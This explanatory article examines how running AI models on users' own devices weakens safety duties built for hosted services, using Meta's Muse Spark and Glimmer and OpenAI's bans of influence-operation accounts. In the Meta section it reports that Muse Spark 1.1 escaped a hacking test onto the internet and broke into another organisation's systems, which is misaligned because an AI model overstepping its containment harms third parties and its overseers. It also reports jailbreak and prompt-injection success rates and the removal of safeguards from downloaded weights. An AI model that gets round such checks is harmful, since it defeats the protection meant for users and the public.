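# On-device AI inference and the safety rules written for hosted AI services

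## Why it matters to regulation where a model runs

On-device AI inference means running a trained AI model on hardware that the user holds, such as a phone, a laptop or a home graphics card. Most people still use large language models through servers operated by the model's developer or a cloud company, and many AI safety rules are written on the assumption that models run there. A company that runs the model itself can monitor how people use it, close an account, report an incident and switch the model off. When the model runs on the user's own machine, nobody is left to perform some of the duties in those rules, and others stay with a company that cannot see how the model is used. On-device inference is no longer only for hobbyists. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (2026), a review of attacks and defences, describes it as a mainstream design choice where privacy or a quick response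 matters.

### One request by two routes

Inference means running a trained model to produce an output. Training produces a very large set of numbers, called weights, and anyone who has them and suitable hardware can run the model.

Suppose a tenant wants a chatbot to summarise a lease. With a hosted service, the text of the lease goes to a provider-operated endpoint, a server run by or for the model's provider that handles every request. The server typically checks the tenant's account, if only because the provider bills by usage or limits requests. The provider may also add hidden instructions and run filters that block prohibited requests. The model then writes the summary on the provider's chips, and the tenant never receives the model's weights. As Sokhansanj (2025) points out in *Local AI Governance*, such a provider can log every prompt and response, look for suspicious patterns of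 use and update the model as soon as somebody finds a flaw.

To run a model on a laptop, the tenant first downloads an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone may download, from a repository such as Hugging Face. A program then loads the weights into memory and does the arithmetic for each token. *Open at the Edge, Captured at the Center* (Lee, Li and Widder, 2026) studies one widely used program, llama.cpp, which Georgi Gerganov began in March 2023 to run Meta's LLaMA models on ordinary processors. Moving billions of weights from memory to the processor for each new token is often the slow part, which is why quantisation, storing each weight with fewer bits, helps so much. A model with 7 billion weights takes up about 14 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and about 3.5 at 4 bits, with some loss of quality. After the download the laptop can be offline, and any log it keeps of the conversation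 is on the tenant's own disk.

"Open-weight" and "on-device" are different properties. A company can host an open-weight model on its own servers, where users reach it through an endpoint. A phone maker can ship a model that runs on the phone without publishing the weights. An app that runs its model locally may still require an account, send usage data to the provider and fetch updates. The provider loses all sight of how the model is used only when the user controls both the weights and the software that runs them.

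### What each duty needs

A deployment-point obligation is a duty that somebody can meet only where the model is running. Four of them matter most here.

| Obligation | What it needs | What is left when users run downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring use | Logs of prompts and outputs | Nothing, unless the software sends data back |
| Enforcing a usage policy (the provider's terms on what a model may be used for) | Logs, an identified user, and a way to refuse or cut off service | Written terms, and perhaps a lawsuit if the developer learns of a breach |
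| Reporting incidents | Knowledge of the incident, and enough detail to trace it to the model | Word from victims, police, researchers or the press |
| Correcting or withdrawing a model | Control over the copy in use | A new version that users may ignore; old copies keep working |

To ban someone for abusing a model, a hosted provider needs both logs that show the abuse and accounts that identify the user. It can switch the model off without knowing anything about its users. A repository can delete its own copy of a downloadable model, but Sokhansanj recounts a case in which Hugging Face took down a model for breaking its terms and other sites continued to offer it.

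Duties that a developer performs before release, such as testing and documentation, do not depend on whether the model is hosted. A model's trained habit of refusing certain requests is also stored in the weights, but whoever holds the weights can remove such safeguards without the developer knowing. In an informal test in May 2025, Sokhansanj asked hosted and local models for election disinformation. The hosted models refused, except one that complied for American elections but not French ones, while the local models mostly complied. When asked for politically violent material, the local models generally refused too. Sokhansanj offers the test as an illustration, and it is weak evidence about the effect of location because the hosted and local models were also different models.

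### Arbitrage, and moves that only look like it

In law, regulatory arbitrage means changing the form of an activity so that a lighter rule applies while its substance stays the same. In *Regulatory Arbitrage*, Fleischer (2010) describes how parties use the gap between a deal's economics and its regulatory treatment, restructuring the deal to reduce regulatory costs while leaving its economics largely unchanged. Elizabeth Pollman's *Tech, Regulatory Arbitrage, and Limits* gives two examples from the technology industry. Facebook changed its terms to reduce the exposure of its user data to strict European privacy law, and Uber structured its business to classify its workers as something other than employees.

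Moving a model off the server can fit Fleischer's definition well. A company might offer a homework helper through its own servers, then ship the same helper as a download the next year. Its customers would get much the same product, but the company would no longer have the logs that might have obliged it to report something. Competition would not necessarily close the gap between hosted and local services. In financial arbitrage, trading pulls two prices for the same thing together, but Partnoy (2019) argues in *The Law of Two Prices* that regulatory costs can keep them apart indefinitely. If that also applies here, a hosted service that pays for monitoring and a local one that does not could coexist for years.

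Most of the recorded reasons for running models locally are innocent. In his manifesto for llama.cpp, Gerganov wrote of bringing ideas "from the cloud to the device, in the hands of users". Moody (2026), in *How The Spread Of Local AI Models Makes Copyright Enforcement Harder*, notes that local users stop paying per request and stop sharing their data with AI companies, and that copyright holders lose a place to enforce their rights as a result. That last effect can occur without anyone planning it. Pollman uses the term "legal mismatch" for cases where existing law does not fit a new business model or invention.

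Moving a model in-house creates the same gap in monitoring whether a hospital does it for confidentiality or a company does it to escape scrutiny. But the motive matters a good deal for the remedy. Partnoy holds that intentions count in judging arbitrage, and a rule that applies only to those who intend to avoid regulation would cover the company but not the hospital. That may be the right result for the hospital, but it would leave most local use unmonitored.

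It also matters who moves inference from a server to the device. A developer can publish a model's weights, an app maker can bundle a small model with its app, a device maker can build one into the operating system, and a user can download one. The companies may leave regulatory duties behind when they do this. Users usually had no such duties, but running the model themselves frees them from the provider's usage policy and its power to close their accounts.

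In a post on the University of Oxford (2019) law faculty's blog, Pollman lists the legal, professional, ethical and political constraints that Fleischer found on arbitrage, along with transaction costs. Several of these look weak for on-device AI. Tax shelters need advisers, who have reputations to lose, but a person can download a model without one, and tools such as llama.cpp have reduced the transaction costs to an evening's work or less.

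### Napster, Grokster and the missing index

Courts have faced this problem before with music file-sharing. Napster's users copied songs directly from one another's computers, and the company kept none of them on its servers. Users registered with a name and password, and Napster's software sent the names of their music files to the company's servers, which kept a searchable index.

In *A&M Records, Inc. v. Napster, Inc.* (2001), the US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit upheld the finding that the record companies would probably win on two grounds, contributory and vicarious infringement. Contributory infringement means knowingly helping others to infringe, and the industry had told Napster of more than 12,000 infringing files. Vicarious infringement requires the right and ability to supervise the infringers and a financial interest in what they do. Napster had reserved the right to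 close any account for any reason, and it could search its own index, which the court counted as part of the "premises" that Napster could police. The court said it would not hold an operator liable for contributory infringement merely because its system could be used to infringe. Like Napster, a hosted AI provider has identified users, records and a means of intervening.

Grokster and StreamCast gave away file-sharing programs that worked without a central index. On Grokster's network, some users' computers did the indexing, while some versions of StreamCast's software passed requests from one user's computer to the next. The lower courts held that the companies were not liable because they did not know who was copying what. In *MGM Studios v. Grokster* (2005), the US Supreme Court unanimously set that ruling aside, without finding that the companies had any control over their users. It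 held that a company is liable for its users' infringement if it supplied a product intending them to infringe copyright with it, and if its statements or other active steps clearly show that intention. There was ample evidence of that purpose. In internal papers, StreamCast discussed capturing Napster's users if a court shut Napster down. Neither company had tried to build a filter, and both earned more from advertising as use of the software grew.

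Under a footnote in the opinion, however, failing to prevent infringement is not enough for contributory liability if the product has substantial lawful uses and there is no other evidence of intent. A company with the same software that was more discreet than StreamCast might well have won. The trial court later found that StreamCast had induced infringement, according to *Peer-to-Peer and Indirect Liability*, Wendy Seltzer's course page on these cases. Seltzer asks her students whether redesigning software after a court ruling is inducement or sensible risk management, and the question applies equally to a company that decides to ship weights instead of running a service.

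The Supreme Court has since narrowed the rule further. In March 2026 it threw out a $1 billion verdict against Cox, an internet provider that had kept serving customers whom rightsholders had repeatedly accused of illegal downloading. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) explains that contributory liability now requires that a company induced the infringement or offered a service tailored to it. Knowing that some customers infringe is not enough. The Service expects the ruling to also make it harder to sue AI companies over their users' infringement. Vicarious liability remains, but it requires the right and ability to supervise, which a company that only publishes weights does not have. These are copyright rules, and a legislature can write different ones for AI safety, but they suggest that American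 courts will not readily create a duty of supervision for a distributor that cannot supervise.

In *When Code Isn't Law*, Wu (2003) compared the programmer to a tax lawyer who looks for the weak spot in a particular law. Copyright's weak spot was its dependence on gatekeepers, the few intermediaries able to distribute works on a mass scale. File-sharing programs were designed to work without them, which left rightsholders to pursue individual users. Wu thought few other areas of law were so exposed, partly because copyright also lacked moral support, as people saw little wrong with copying music at home. AI safety rules also depend on gatekeepers, but moral support for them must vary with the harm, since hardly anyone sees fraud as being as acceptable as copying a song.

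Enforcing rules against individual users is harder for on-device AI than it was for file sharing. The record industry sued individual users, and Justice Breyer's separate opinion in Grokster cited survey figures showing that the number of Americans downloading files fell from about 35 million before the first lawsuits to 23 million a year later. The industry could find people who shared files because anyone running the software could search for what others were offering. A model running on a laptop offers nothing to the network, so its users can't be found this way.

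### Rules for data centres that regulators can see

Sokhansanj, an engineer and lawyer, argues in a 2025 literature review that lawmakers and scholars have assumed, usually without saying so, that AI runs in data centres, where it is at least partly visible. Regulators can monitor data centres because they require heavy investment and occupy buildings, but they have no comparable way to monitor laptops. Sokhansanj judged that local models trailed the best proprietary ones by only months. China can block foreign AI services at its national firewall, he observes, but the firewall can't stop people from using a model once they have downloaded it or carried it across the border on a drive. Licences that forbid harmful uses are also ineffective for local models, because providers usually enforce their terms by cutting off access to their own servers. Inspecting personal computers would be impractical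 and, in his view, would violate individual rights.

He is most persuasive about the four obligations in the table above. He is less persuasive when he extends his criticism to regulation in general, because he accepts that training the most advanced models may still require massive data centres, and regulators can find a developer that has one and make it test what it builds. The EU AI Act, for example, defines separate roles for those who supply AI and those who use it. He also admits that there is little evidence about the misuse of local models, because it is hard to trace.

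Sokhansanj does not want local AI stopped. Researchers have used local models to anonymise radiology reports without sending patients' data to an outside company, and lawyers can use them without putting confidential communications on somebody else's server. Local models work without a connection and may cost less. A provider cannot raise the price of a model the user already holds, or discontinue it. Sokhansanj gives particular weight to political freedom, because activists can draft material without a company or a state reading it, and can ask about subjects that hosted services refuse out of excessive caution. All these benefits come from the provider's absence, which is a problem for regulators.

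He proposes remedies meant to keep the benefits. The technical ones are voluntary labels for AI-generated content, community monitoring of open-source projects, and "ethical runtime environments", software around the model in which users set their own limits. For example, a therapist might block output that could harm vulnerable patients, and a parent might set boundaries for a child. For policy, he wants many overlapping centres of authority, a say for affected communities, and safe harbours that shield developers and users from liability if they take verifiable precautions. Ohio already offers similar protection to organisations that suffer a data breach despite reasonable security.

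These measures would help people who want to behave well. The runtime environment is designed to be optional, so a user can switch it off, and it cannot replace an account ban. The safe harbour is a stronger measure because it offers legal protection in return, but this matters only to people who fear being sued.

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) starts from a similar worry, that closing off open weights would push the problem into less visible places, but proposes firmer measures. These are pilot schemes for controls built into chips, voluntary at first, and legal liability for commercial distributors of open-weight models when harm was foreseeable. Sokhansanj fears that liability drives developers into hiding, whereas the case for distributor liability assumes that commercial distributors are too visible to hide and will take more care if they have to pay for harm.

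Lee and colleagues examined 7,681 code contributions to llama.cpp, and their findings lend some support to that assumption. The share from individuals fell from roughly 65% in the earliest quarters to about 30% by 2026, as the share from companies and the core team grew. In February 2026 the founding team joined Hugging Face, so one company now distributes many open models and employs the people who maintain a leading program for running them. Chip makers write much of the code that makes models run well on their hardware. A regulator looking for an enforcement point, an actor or step at which a rule can be applied, could start with these companies. They can refuse to host a file or stop supporting a format, but they cannot see what a user types into a model running on a laptop.

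## Meta's Muse Spark and Muse Glimmer: a hosted model and its downloadable descendant

In 2026 Meta released two related AI models, one hosted and one downloadable. Muse Spark, released on 8 April, was the hosted model behind the Meta AI chatbot. Meta had published the weights of its earlier Llama models but kept Spark proprietary, and *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (Ars Technica, 2026) called it a clean break with Llama. On 10 August Meta released Muse Glimmer, a model of about 30 billion weights, derived from Spark, that anyone may download. Because Meta made both, differences in what it can do about misuse come mostly from where the models run, and much less from how careful the developer is.

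The contrast lasted just over two months, until Meta also released the weights of a newer Spark on 15 October, announced in *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). The title of PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) identifies it as version 1.2. Glimmer is therefore best compared with the Spark of April 2026, but the October release is relevant to how long a hosted model's weights stay unreleased.

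### Distillation

Distillation trains a small model, the student, to imitate a large one, the teacher. In ordinary training, a model predicts the next token (a word or part of one) in a text, and the training program adjusts the model to make the actual next token more likely. In the classic form of distillation, the teacher gives a probability for every possible next token and the student learns to match the whole list. If the teacher puts 70% on "lease", 20% on "contract" and 10% on "tenancy", the student learns that all three are plausible, which it could not learn from a single right answer. Training minimises −Σ p(t) log q(t), where p(t) is the teacher's probability for token t and q(t) is the student's. The sum is smallest when the two lists agree. In a simpler form, the teacher writes many answers and the student trains on them as text. In the model card, the document that accompanies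 Glimmer's weights, Meta doesn't specify which form it used.

As a distilled model, Glimmer has its own weights rather than a compressed copy of Spark's, and nobody can recover Spark from them. Glimmer may have learned some of Spark's skills better than others, so tests of Spark are only indirect evidence about Glimmer. Meta also trained Glimmer separately for safety, first on curated examples of safe behaviour and then with reinforcement learning that penalised policy violations.

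### Fitting Glimmer on a graphics card

At 2 bytes per weight, 30 billion weights need about 60 gigabytes of memory. SiliconANGLE's *Meta releases open-weights Muse Glimmer model with 30B parameters* (2026) gives 55 gigabytes, which is nearly the same amount in the slightly larger binary units that many programs use. High-end gaming cards typically have only 24 or 32 gigabytes.

Quantisation closes the gap by storing most weights as 4-bit numbers. A 4-bit number can take only 16 values, so quantisation programs divide the weights into small blocks and give each block its own scaling factor. Storing these factors brings the average to roughly 4.5 bits per weight, at which 30 billion weights take up about 17 gigabytes. The smaller of the two text files in Meta's *Muse-Glimmer-30B-GGUF*, the version of Glimmer for llama.cpp, is 16.8 gigabytes. The match is partly luck, because that file leaves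 out the part of the model that reads images, about 1.8 billion weights, and its true average is nearer 4.8 bits. Meta reports that the 16.8-gigabyte version loses 1.0% of accuracy on average over 15 benchmarks, and that a 19.7-gigabyte version for 32-gigabyte cards loses 0.2%.

The card must also hold the model's record of the conversation so far, known as the KV cache. In 2025 the research group Epoch AI allowed about 6.6 gigabytes for this cache and 2 for other overheads, and calculated that a 24-gigabyte card could run a model of at most 27 billion weights. Glimmer is larger than that but still fits, because Meta designed it to keep a small cache. Three of every four layers use only the last 2,048 tokens, and the others store unusually little for each token. Based on the dimensions in the model card, a conversation of 131,072 tokens, about as long as a book, needs less than 2 gigabytes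 of cache.

The processor has to read all the weights for each token, so its maximum speed in tokens per second is roughly the memory bandwidth divided by the size of the model. Nvidia rates its RTX 5090 gaming card at about 1,790 gigabytes per second, and dividing that by the model's 16.8 gigabytes gives a limit of 107 tokens per second. Meta measured 74.9. Apple rates its M4 Max laptop chip at up to 546 gigabytes per second, which gives a limit of about 32, and Meta measured 23.7. Both devices reached a little over 70% of the limit, so the rule is good enough for judging what a given machine can run.

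Speculative decoding gets around this limit. A small extra model predicts a block of 16 tokens, and Glimmer checks the whole block in one pass, keeping the tokens that match its own predictions. One reading of the weights can then yield several tokens. With this method, Meta measured averages of 233.4 tokens per second on the Nvidia card and 37.8 on the M4 Max, both much faster than people read.

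Muse Spark Open needs more expensive hardware. Its 816 billion weights determine how much memory it needs, but it uses only 42 billion for each token, which determines how fast it runs. At one byte per weight it would need 816 gigabytes, and Meta runs it on two Apple Mac Studio desktops with up to 512 gigabytes each. Each machine's memory bandwidth of 1.2 terabytes per second would allow about 29 tokens per second if the machines took turns, and twice that if they shared the work perfectly. AiSeek (2026), a site that summarises AI news, gives Apple's own figure of more than 36 tokens per second on four Macs. Few households own two such machines, but a small company could buy them.

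### What Meta can do about each model

Meta needed monitoring to justify releasing Spark. Its *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, dated 28 April 2026, rated Spark without safeguards as "high risk" for chemical and biological weapons, because Meta could not rule out that the model would materially help an attacker. Meta then lowered the rating to "moderate or lower" on the basis of several safeguards. One of these, refusal, is trained into the weights. Others detect and deter persistent malicious use and track suspicious users' behaviour over time, and these work only at an endpoint run by the provider.

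Meta's own tests suggest why refusal was not enough. When an automated attacker adapted its approach over several turns, it got Spark to break Meta's content policy in 44.6% of cases. A hosted provider may notice someone who keeps trying. In a separate test of requests for help with cyberattacks, attackers succeeded 9.0% of the time against the model and 8.2% against the full Meta AI product, so the surrounding system added little protection there. But that test did not follow one user over weeks, the situation in which monitoring should help most.

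Glimmer runs without a network connection, and Meta receives no record of what people ask it. Meta can see only download counts, which don't show how many people use the model or what they use it for. The Hugging Face page for the llama.cpp version showed 136,783 downloads in the preceding month.

Other companies can also host Glimmer. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) explains how to rent a server that runs it, and NVIDIA (2026) offers a trial service under its own terms. These companies could enforce rules on the people who use their servers, but a user they turn away can still download the weights.

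**Enforcing a usage policy.** Meta can refuse a request to Spark or cut off the person making it. It can't do either once someone has downloaded Glimmer, and it has also given up most of its contractual rights, because the Apache 2.0 licence doesn't restrict what people use the model for. The licence's conditions cover matters such as keeping copyright notices and marking changed files. Someone who uses Glimmer to write scam messages may be committing a crime but is not breaching the licence.

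Meta's older Llama licences required users to follow an acceptable use policy. Developers disliked those licences, and Willison (2026), in *Introducing Muse Glimmer*, welcomed the "clean" Apache licence as an improvement on the "janky" ones. Meta still mentions a usage policy in Glimmer's model card, but the card has only "[link]" where the address should be. Even with a working link, it is hard to see how a policy mentioned in a model card could bind somebody who received the weights under Apache 2.0. Meta also states that the model is not intended for people under 18, and leaves deployers to manage the risks to younger users.

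The loss of a use restriction matters less because Meta could rarely have discovered a breach. The restriction would mainly have constrained companies, whose lawyers read licences. Meta returned to its own licence, with limited commercial terms, for Muse Spark Open.

**Reporting incidents.** On 5 August 2026, five days before it released Glimmer, Meta disclosed that Muse Spark 1.1 had reached the public internet during a test of its hacking abilities and broken into another organisation's systems. Two days later, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) sent Meta a letter asking about its containment, its detection of anomalies and its decision to reduce the model's safeguards for the test. Meta could disclose the incident because it was running the model, and the senator knew whom to ask. If Glimmer did the same thing on a home computer, the victim would see an intrusion, but any record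 that an AI model had carried it out would be on the attacker's disk. Meta would probably hear about it only if police seized the machine or the attacker talked.

**Correcting or withdrawing the model.** Before Spark's launch, outside testers found a handful of ways around its safeguards. Meta fixed most of them in Meta AI, and it can still fix any that are found later. Early copies of Glimmer's llama.cpp files contained a faulty template that could give the model conflicting instructions about how long to reason. Meta corrected the files and asked anyone who had already downloaded them to download them again, but it cannot force them to. If the fault had been dangerous, Meta could have removed the files from its own page, but the Apache licence is irrevocable and lets others keep distributing their copies.

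The developers of the software that runs Glimmer had some influence at the start. Versions of llama.cpp from before 10 August cannot load the model, so most people could not use it at home until the maintainers added support, which they did on the day of release. Working versions are now in circulation, so dropping support from future ones would have little effect on people who already have the model.

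Glimmer is a poor example of regulatory arbitrage, because Meta kept running Spark and paying for its safeguards while releasing Glimmer as a weaker product beside it. *Meta launches new open-weight AI models, as Mark Zuckerberg knocks U.S. ‘restrictions’* (Nolan, 2026) suggests a commercial motive, with Meta wanting to regain momentum after its recent models had fallen short of those from OpenAI and Anthropic. Even so, the obligations tied to hosting lapsed for Glimmer. Duties that apply when a company places a model on the market, including most provider duties under the EU AI Act, are less affected by the move from hosted to downloadable models.

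### How Meta judged Glimmer safe to release

Meta's internal procedure for catastrophic risks, the Advanced AI Scaling Framework, applies to what the company calls "Frontier AI". Meta put Glimmer outside that definition because it is generally less capable than Spark, but assessed it anyway "as a matter of prudence". It rated Glimmer "moderate or lower" in all three of the framework's domains, which are chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and loss of control over the model.

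Only the first rating is based on tests that Meta describes in the card. Glimmer scored lower than Spark on all six of the chemistry and biology benchmarks that Meta reports for both. The gap was about 2 percentage points on a multiple-choice test of hazardous biological knowledge and about 13 on a virology troubleshooting test. Meta also ran tests on the practical obstacles that usually stop attackers, and again reached a rating of "moderate or lower".

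Meta inferred Glimmer's ratings for cyberattacks and loss of control from those of Spark 1.0, which is broadly more capable and had received "moderate or lower" in both domains. The inference is reasonable with respect to ability, because Meta based Spark's cyber rating mainly on how far the model was from being able to automate serious attacks. But Meta also counted monitoring for cyber misuse as a control, and Glimmer has no such monitoring. People also use the two models differently. Meta described its tests of Spark as an autonomous agent as a baseline for the future, because most of the threats it considered required tools that users could not yet connect. Glimmer is built for agents that use tools. In a test of attacks that try to hijack an agent through instructions hidden in the material it reads, 28.4% succeeded against Glimmer, compared with 25.6% against Google's similarly sized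 Gemma 4 and 40.3% against Alibaba's Qwen 3.6.

Meta does not specify in the card which version of Spark was Glimmer's teacher. *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026), published a month before Glimmer, states that Meta could no longer rule out "high risk" in the cyber domain before safeguards were applied. That is a reason to test Glimmer directly, though it doesn't make Glimmer dangerous, since a student can be much weaker than its teacher.

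For everyday uses such as chatbots, Meta evaluated Glimmer with input and output filters, and it recommends that others add such protections. The files it lists as released include the weights, the compressed versions, the small model for speculative decoding and the image encoder, but no filters. A person who follows the instructions for llama.cpp therefore runs a different system from the one Meta tested for those uses. Meta also does not describe in the card any test of a copy with its safeguards removed, the worst case that OpenAI examined for its gpt-oss models.

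Outsiders would also find it hard to check how Meta made the model. Meta describes the training data in a single sentence that lists public material, third-party data and information from its own products. NVIDIA lists the size of the data, how it was collected and the details of the testing data as undisclosed. Meta also withheld the full list of Spark's safeguards, so hosting does not guarantee openness either. But researchers who have Glimmer's weights can test it themselves without Meta's permission and without the model changing during their work.

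Meta's main argument for release was that Glimmer performs about as well as other models of its size and worse than larger open-weight ones, so it is unlikely to enable new threats. This is hard to fault for a single release. If Meta withdrew Glimmer, users could switch to Qwen 3.6, which scores higher on several of the agent benchmarks in Meta's own comparison. The argument is weaker as a general rule, because each release raises the baseline for the next one and no developer using the argument has to account for the combined effect of all the releases.

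### How much capability has moved

How much the loss of these obligations matters depends on what people can do with a model at home. In its 2025 study, Epoch AI compared the best open-weight models that fit on one top gaming graphics card, which then cost under $2,500, with the best models of any kind. The open-weight models trailed by 6 to 12 months. The lag was 7.4 months on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and 12.4 months on LM Arena, where people vote for the answer they prefer. Epoch AI warned that the real lag might be somewhat longer, since developers of small models are more likely to tune them for particular benchmarks.

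Those data end in August 2025, but a rough check on newer models gives a similar answer. Gemma 4, which has 31 billion weights and came out in April 2026, scores 85.7% on GPQA-Diamond in Meta's comparison. The first hosted model to exceed that score in Epoch AI's data was xAI's Grok 4, which came out about nine months earlier, in July 2025, and scored 87%. This check uses one benchmark, on which the leading models were already close to the maximum score, so it shows only that the earlier estimate still looks plausible.

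The lag is shorter if models of any size are counted. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available and looked for the last date on which the leading model had not been significantly better. The average lag was four months, or six if the open model must score strictly higher. In an earlier study covering January 2023 to October 2025, Epoch AI found an average of three months. Most of the open models near the top are too large for a gaming graphics card, so the four-month figure describes what a company with servers can run and is of little use for estimating what a laptop can run.

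Both estimates rely largely on public benchmarks, which developers can train for, deliberately or not. On private benchmarks, whose questions are unpublished, the lag in 2026 looks closer to eight to ten months. The leading companies also don't always release their strongest models, which introduces an error that no benchmark can fix.

In May, Muse Spark scored 155 on Epoch AI's combined index of capability, against 152 for the best open-weight model, Kimi K2.6 from the Chinese company Moonshot. Meta released the weights of Spark 1.2 six months and a week after the first Spark appeared. If the newer version is at least as good, capabilities that Meta offered only through a service in April were available for download by mid-October. By then Meta had a stronger model, Muse Wonder.

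A group at Stanford has tried to measure how much everyday use could move to local models, which a lag in months does not show. In *Maximizing American Gross Domestic Intelligence with Hybrid Inference*, Dunnmon, Narayan and colleagues report that local models with fewer than 20 billion weights correctly answered 88.7% of single-turn chat and reasoning queries. Elsewhere they put the figure at over 80%, from a million real queries, and make clear that it describes a group of local models together, so any one of them would do worse. They want the United States to shift AI work onto personal devices, which gives them a reason to favour high numbers, and their sample leaves out long conversations and agents. Even so, a home computer can probably already handle most of the short questions that people ask chatbots.

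For safety, which queries small models can handle matters more than what share they can handle. Small models are good at writing the convincing email a fraudster needs. Someone looking for an unknown flaw in a bank's software is probably among the minority who still need the strongest model, and has to go to a provider to use it.

### Capability that depends on heavy computation

Local models may matter less over time. In *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, a technical report from the research organisation GovAI, Ord (2025) argues that AI progress now depends less on larger training runs and more on inference, with models working longer on each request. He cites research suggesting that a tenfold increase in inference computation can improve performance as much as a three- to tenfold increase in initial training computation. If developers spend that computation when people use the model,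 the weights alone are worth less, because whoever has them must still pay to run them. Open-weight models would become somewhat less useful and somewhat less dangerous.

The argument is strong for anything that needs scale or speed. A data centre can run thousands of copies of a model at once, while a gaming card can run only a few. Most home users can't run teams of AI agents that divide up a large job, or applications that need quick answers. Meta offers a version of Spark that does more reasoning. Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* assessed that version as a chat interface inside Meta AI, where Meta controls how much computation each user gets.

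It is weaker for a single hard task that can wait. Epoch AI notes that reasoning models can average 20,000 tokens per answer. At Meta's measured speeds with speculative decoding, that takes about a minute and a half on an RTX 5090 and nine minutes on an M4 Max laptop. A hundred times as much reasoning would take about two and a half hours on the card and 15 hours on the laptop. Ord makes this exception himself, noting that an attacker who wants good performance on a few tasks, such as obtaining information about chemical or biological weapons, does not need to run a model at scale. He adds that inference scaling means more models could reach the necessary level.

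Patience helps only up to a point, because two million tokens are far more than fit in Glimmer's context window. The user would have to divide the work into many attempts and pick the best. That works well for a program or a mathematical proof, which a computer can check, but less well for laboratory instructions, where a novice cannot tell the right answer from a plausible wrong one. Ord also expects the largest gains on tasks with verifiable solutions.

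Distillation also weakens the argument. Ord considers a second possibility, in which developers use inference during training by letting one model reason at length and then training another on the results. The developer runs that computation once, and anyone who downloads the new weights benefits. Epoch AI's data and Meta's figures suggest that small models have improved a great deal without getting larger. Qwen 2.5, with 33 billion weights, scored 47% on GPQA-Diamond in September 2024, and Glimmer, which is slightly smaller, scored 83.5% two years later. Part of that gain comes from longer reasoning on the user's own machine, so some inference scaling already happens on home computers.

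Finally, a user with downloaded weights can rent computing power. Seven companies offered Muse Spark Open through their own servers on the day of its release, and others rent out machines on which a customer can run any model. A company that rents out machines may never look at the prompts, but it has the customer's payment record and can switch the machine off.

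## OpenAI's account bans: what monitoring by the provider achieves

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October 2026, describes two groups of ChatGPT accounts that the company had banned, one run from Russia and the other from Iran. The operators used both groups for covert influence operations, which try to sway opinion while hiding who is behind them. OpenAI could investigate the accounts because every request had passed through its servers.

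### What the operators did with ChatGPT

The Russian group, which OpenAI named Dark Clark, worked in Latin America, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation there. OpenAI does not allow access from Russia, so the operators connected through VPNs, which hide a user's location. They controlled a research platform, the Social Research Center, through a fake person called Mia Clark. *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network* (Lautman, 2026) reports that the operators hired researchers, paid their salaries and published more than 60 articles, many containing original research. The researchers apparently did not know they were working for Russians.

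According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), the operators mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to an unknown superior, and in most cases OpenAI did not see them create campaign material with its models. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) mentions exceptions such as fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings, and some of the group's false claims spread far enough to draw fact-checks and official denials.

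In the most successful hoax, according to the operators' own reports, they posed as Lima's education authority in May 2026 and emailed schools, telling them to hold events about Ukraine featuring Stepan Bandera. Bandera was a nationalist leader whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports that a Peruvian outlet covered one such event, a Polish outlet picked up the story, and a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament then suggested an entry ban on people who profess support for Bandera.

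Because a politician had responded to the operation, OpenAI rated it Category 5 on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 to 6 and measures how far a campaign spreads beyond its own accounts. OpenAI had never before disrupted an operation at that level. But the operators took credit for events they had nothing to do with, and one politician's reaction is weak evidence of how many people changed their minds. DiResta (2026) points out in *Production, Persuasion, and Power* that it is still unclear whether such campaigns influence public opinion at all.

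The Iranian group, which OpenAI named Bogus Bylines, relied on ChatGPT more for the campaign itself. Its operators used it to polish long English articles about the conflict between the United States and Iran, and to write pitches to editors under seven invented names. OpenAI found almost 100 articles under those names in about a dozen outlets, one of which had nearly 2 million Facebook followers. It rated the articles Category 4. The group also generated batches of social media comments, which drew few likes or replies and which OpenAI rated only Category 2. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that a few years ago an Iranian operation would have struggled much more to write English that legitimate outlets would publish.

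### From a logged request to a ban

A provider that acts against a campaign like these has to log requests, flag suspicious ones, link the accounts behind them, ban those accounts and warn others. In an earlier example, described in OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), the investigation starts with social media posts that users had generated with ChatGPT. The users wrote their prompts in Russian and told ChatGPT to hide any linguistic clues that they were Russian, an instruction that readers of the posts could not see.

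A modest use of ChatGPT for promotion led OpenAI to a much larger operation. The posts promoted the International Burke Institute, a supposed community of experts in Israel, which led OpenAI to the institute's website. OpenAI's models had produced none of the articles there. OpenAI checked 36 of them and found that 34 were copied from elsewhere on the internet. One user had also generated logos for a dozen Telegram channels and kept asking for summaries of their activity in Russian, which connected those channels to the campaign.

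| Step | What the provider needs | What is possible without an endpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Log requests | Prompts and outputs that pass through its server | Nothing, unless the user's software sends data back |
| Flag suspicious use | Logs to search, or a tip from outside | A tip may still arrive, but the provider has no logs to check it against |
| Link accounts | Records of sign-ups, payments and connections, and similar prompts | Outsiders can link websites and social media accounts |
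| Ban users | Control over access to the model | Platforms can close the accounts that spread the material |
| Warn others | Findings worth passing on | Anyone can issue a warning, usually with less detail |

The first warning of misuse can come from outside the provider. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a network in Cambodia that ran investment, romance, gambling and impersonation scams. OpenAI began investigating after a lead from WhatsApp, and later passed further signals to other companies and the authorities. WhatsApp had noticed the scammers without access to their ChatGPT prompts, which only OpenAI could look up.

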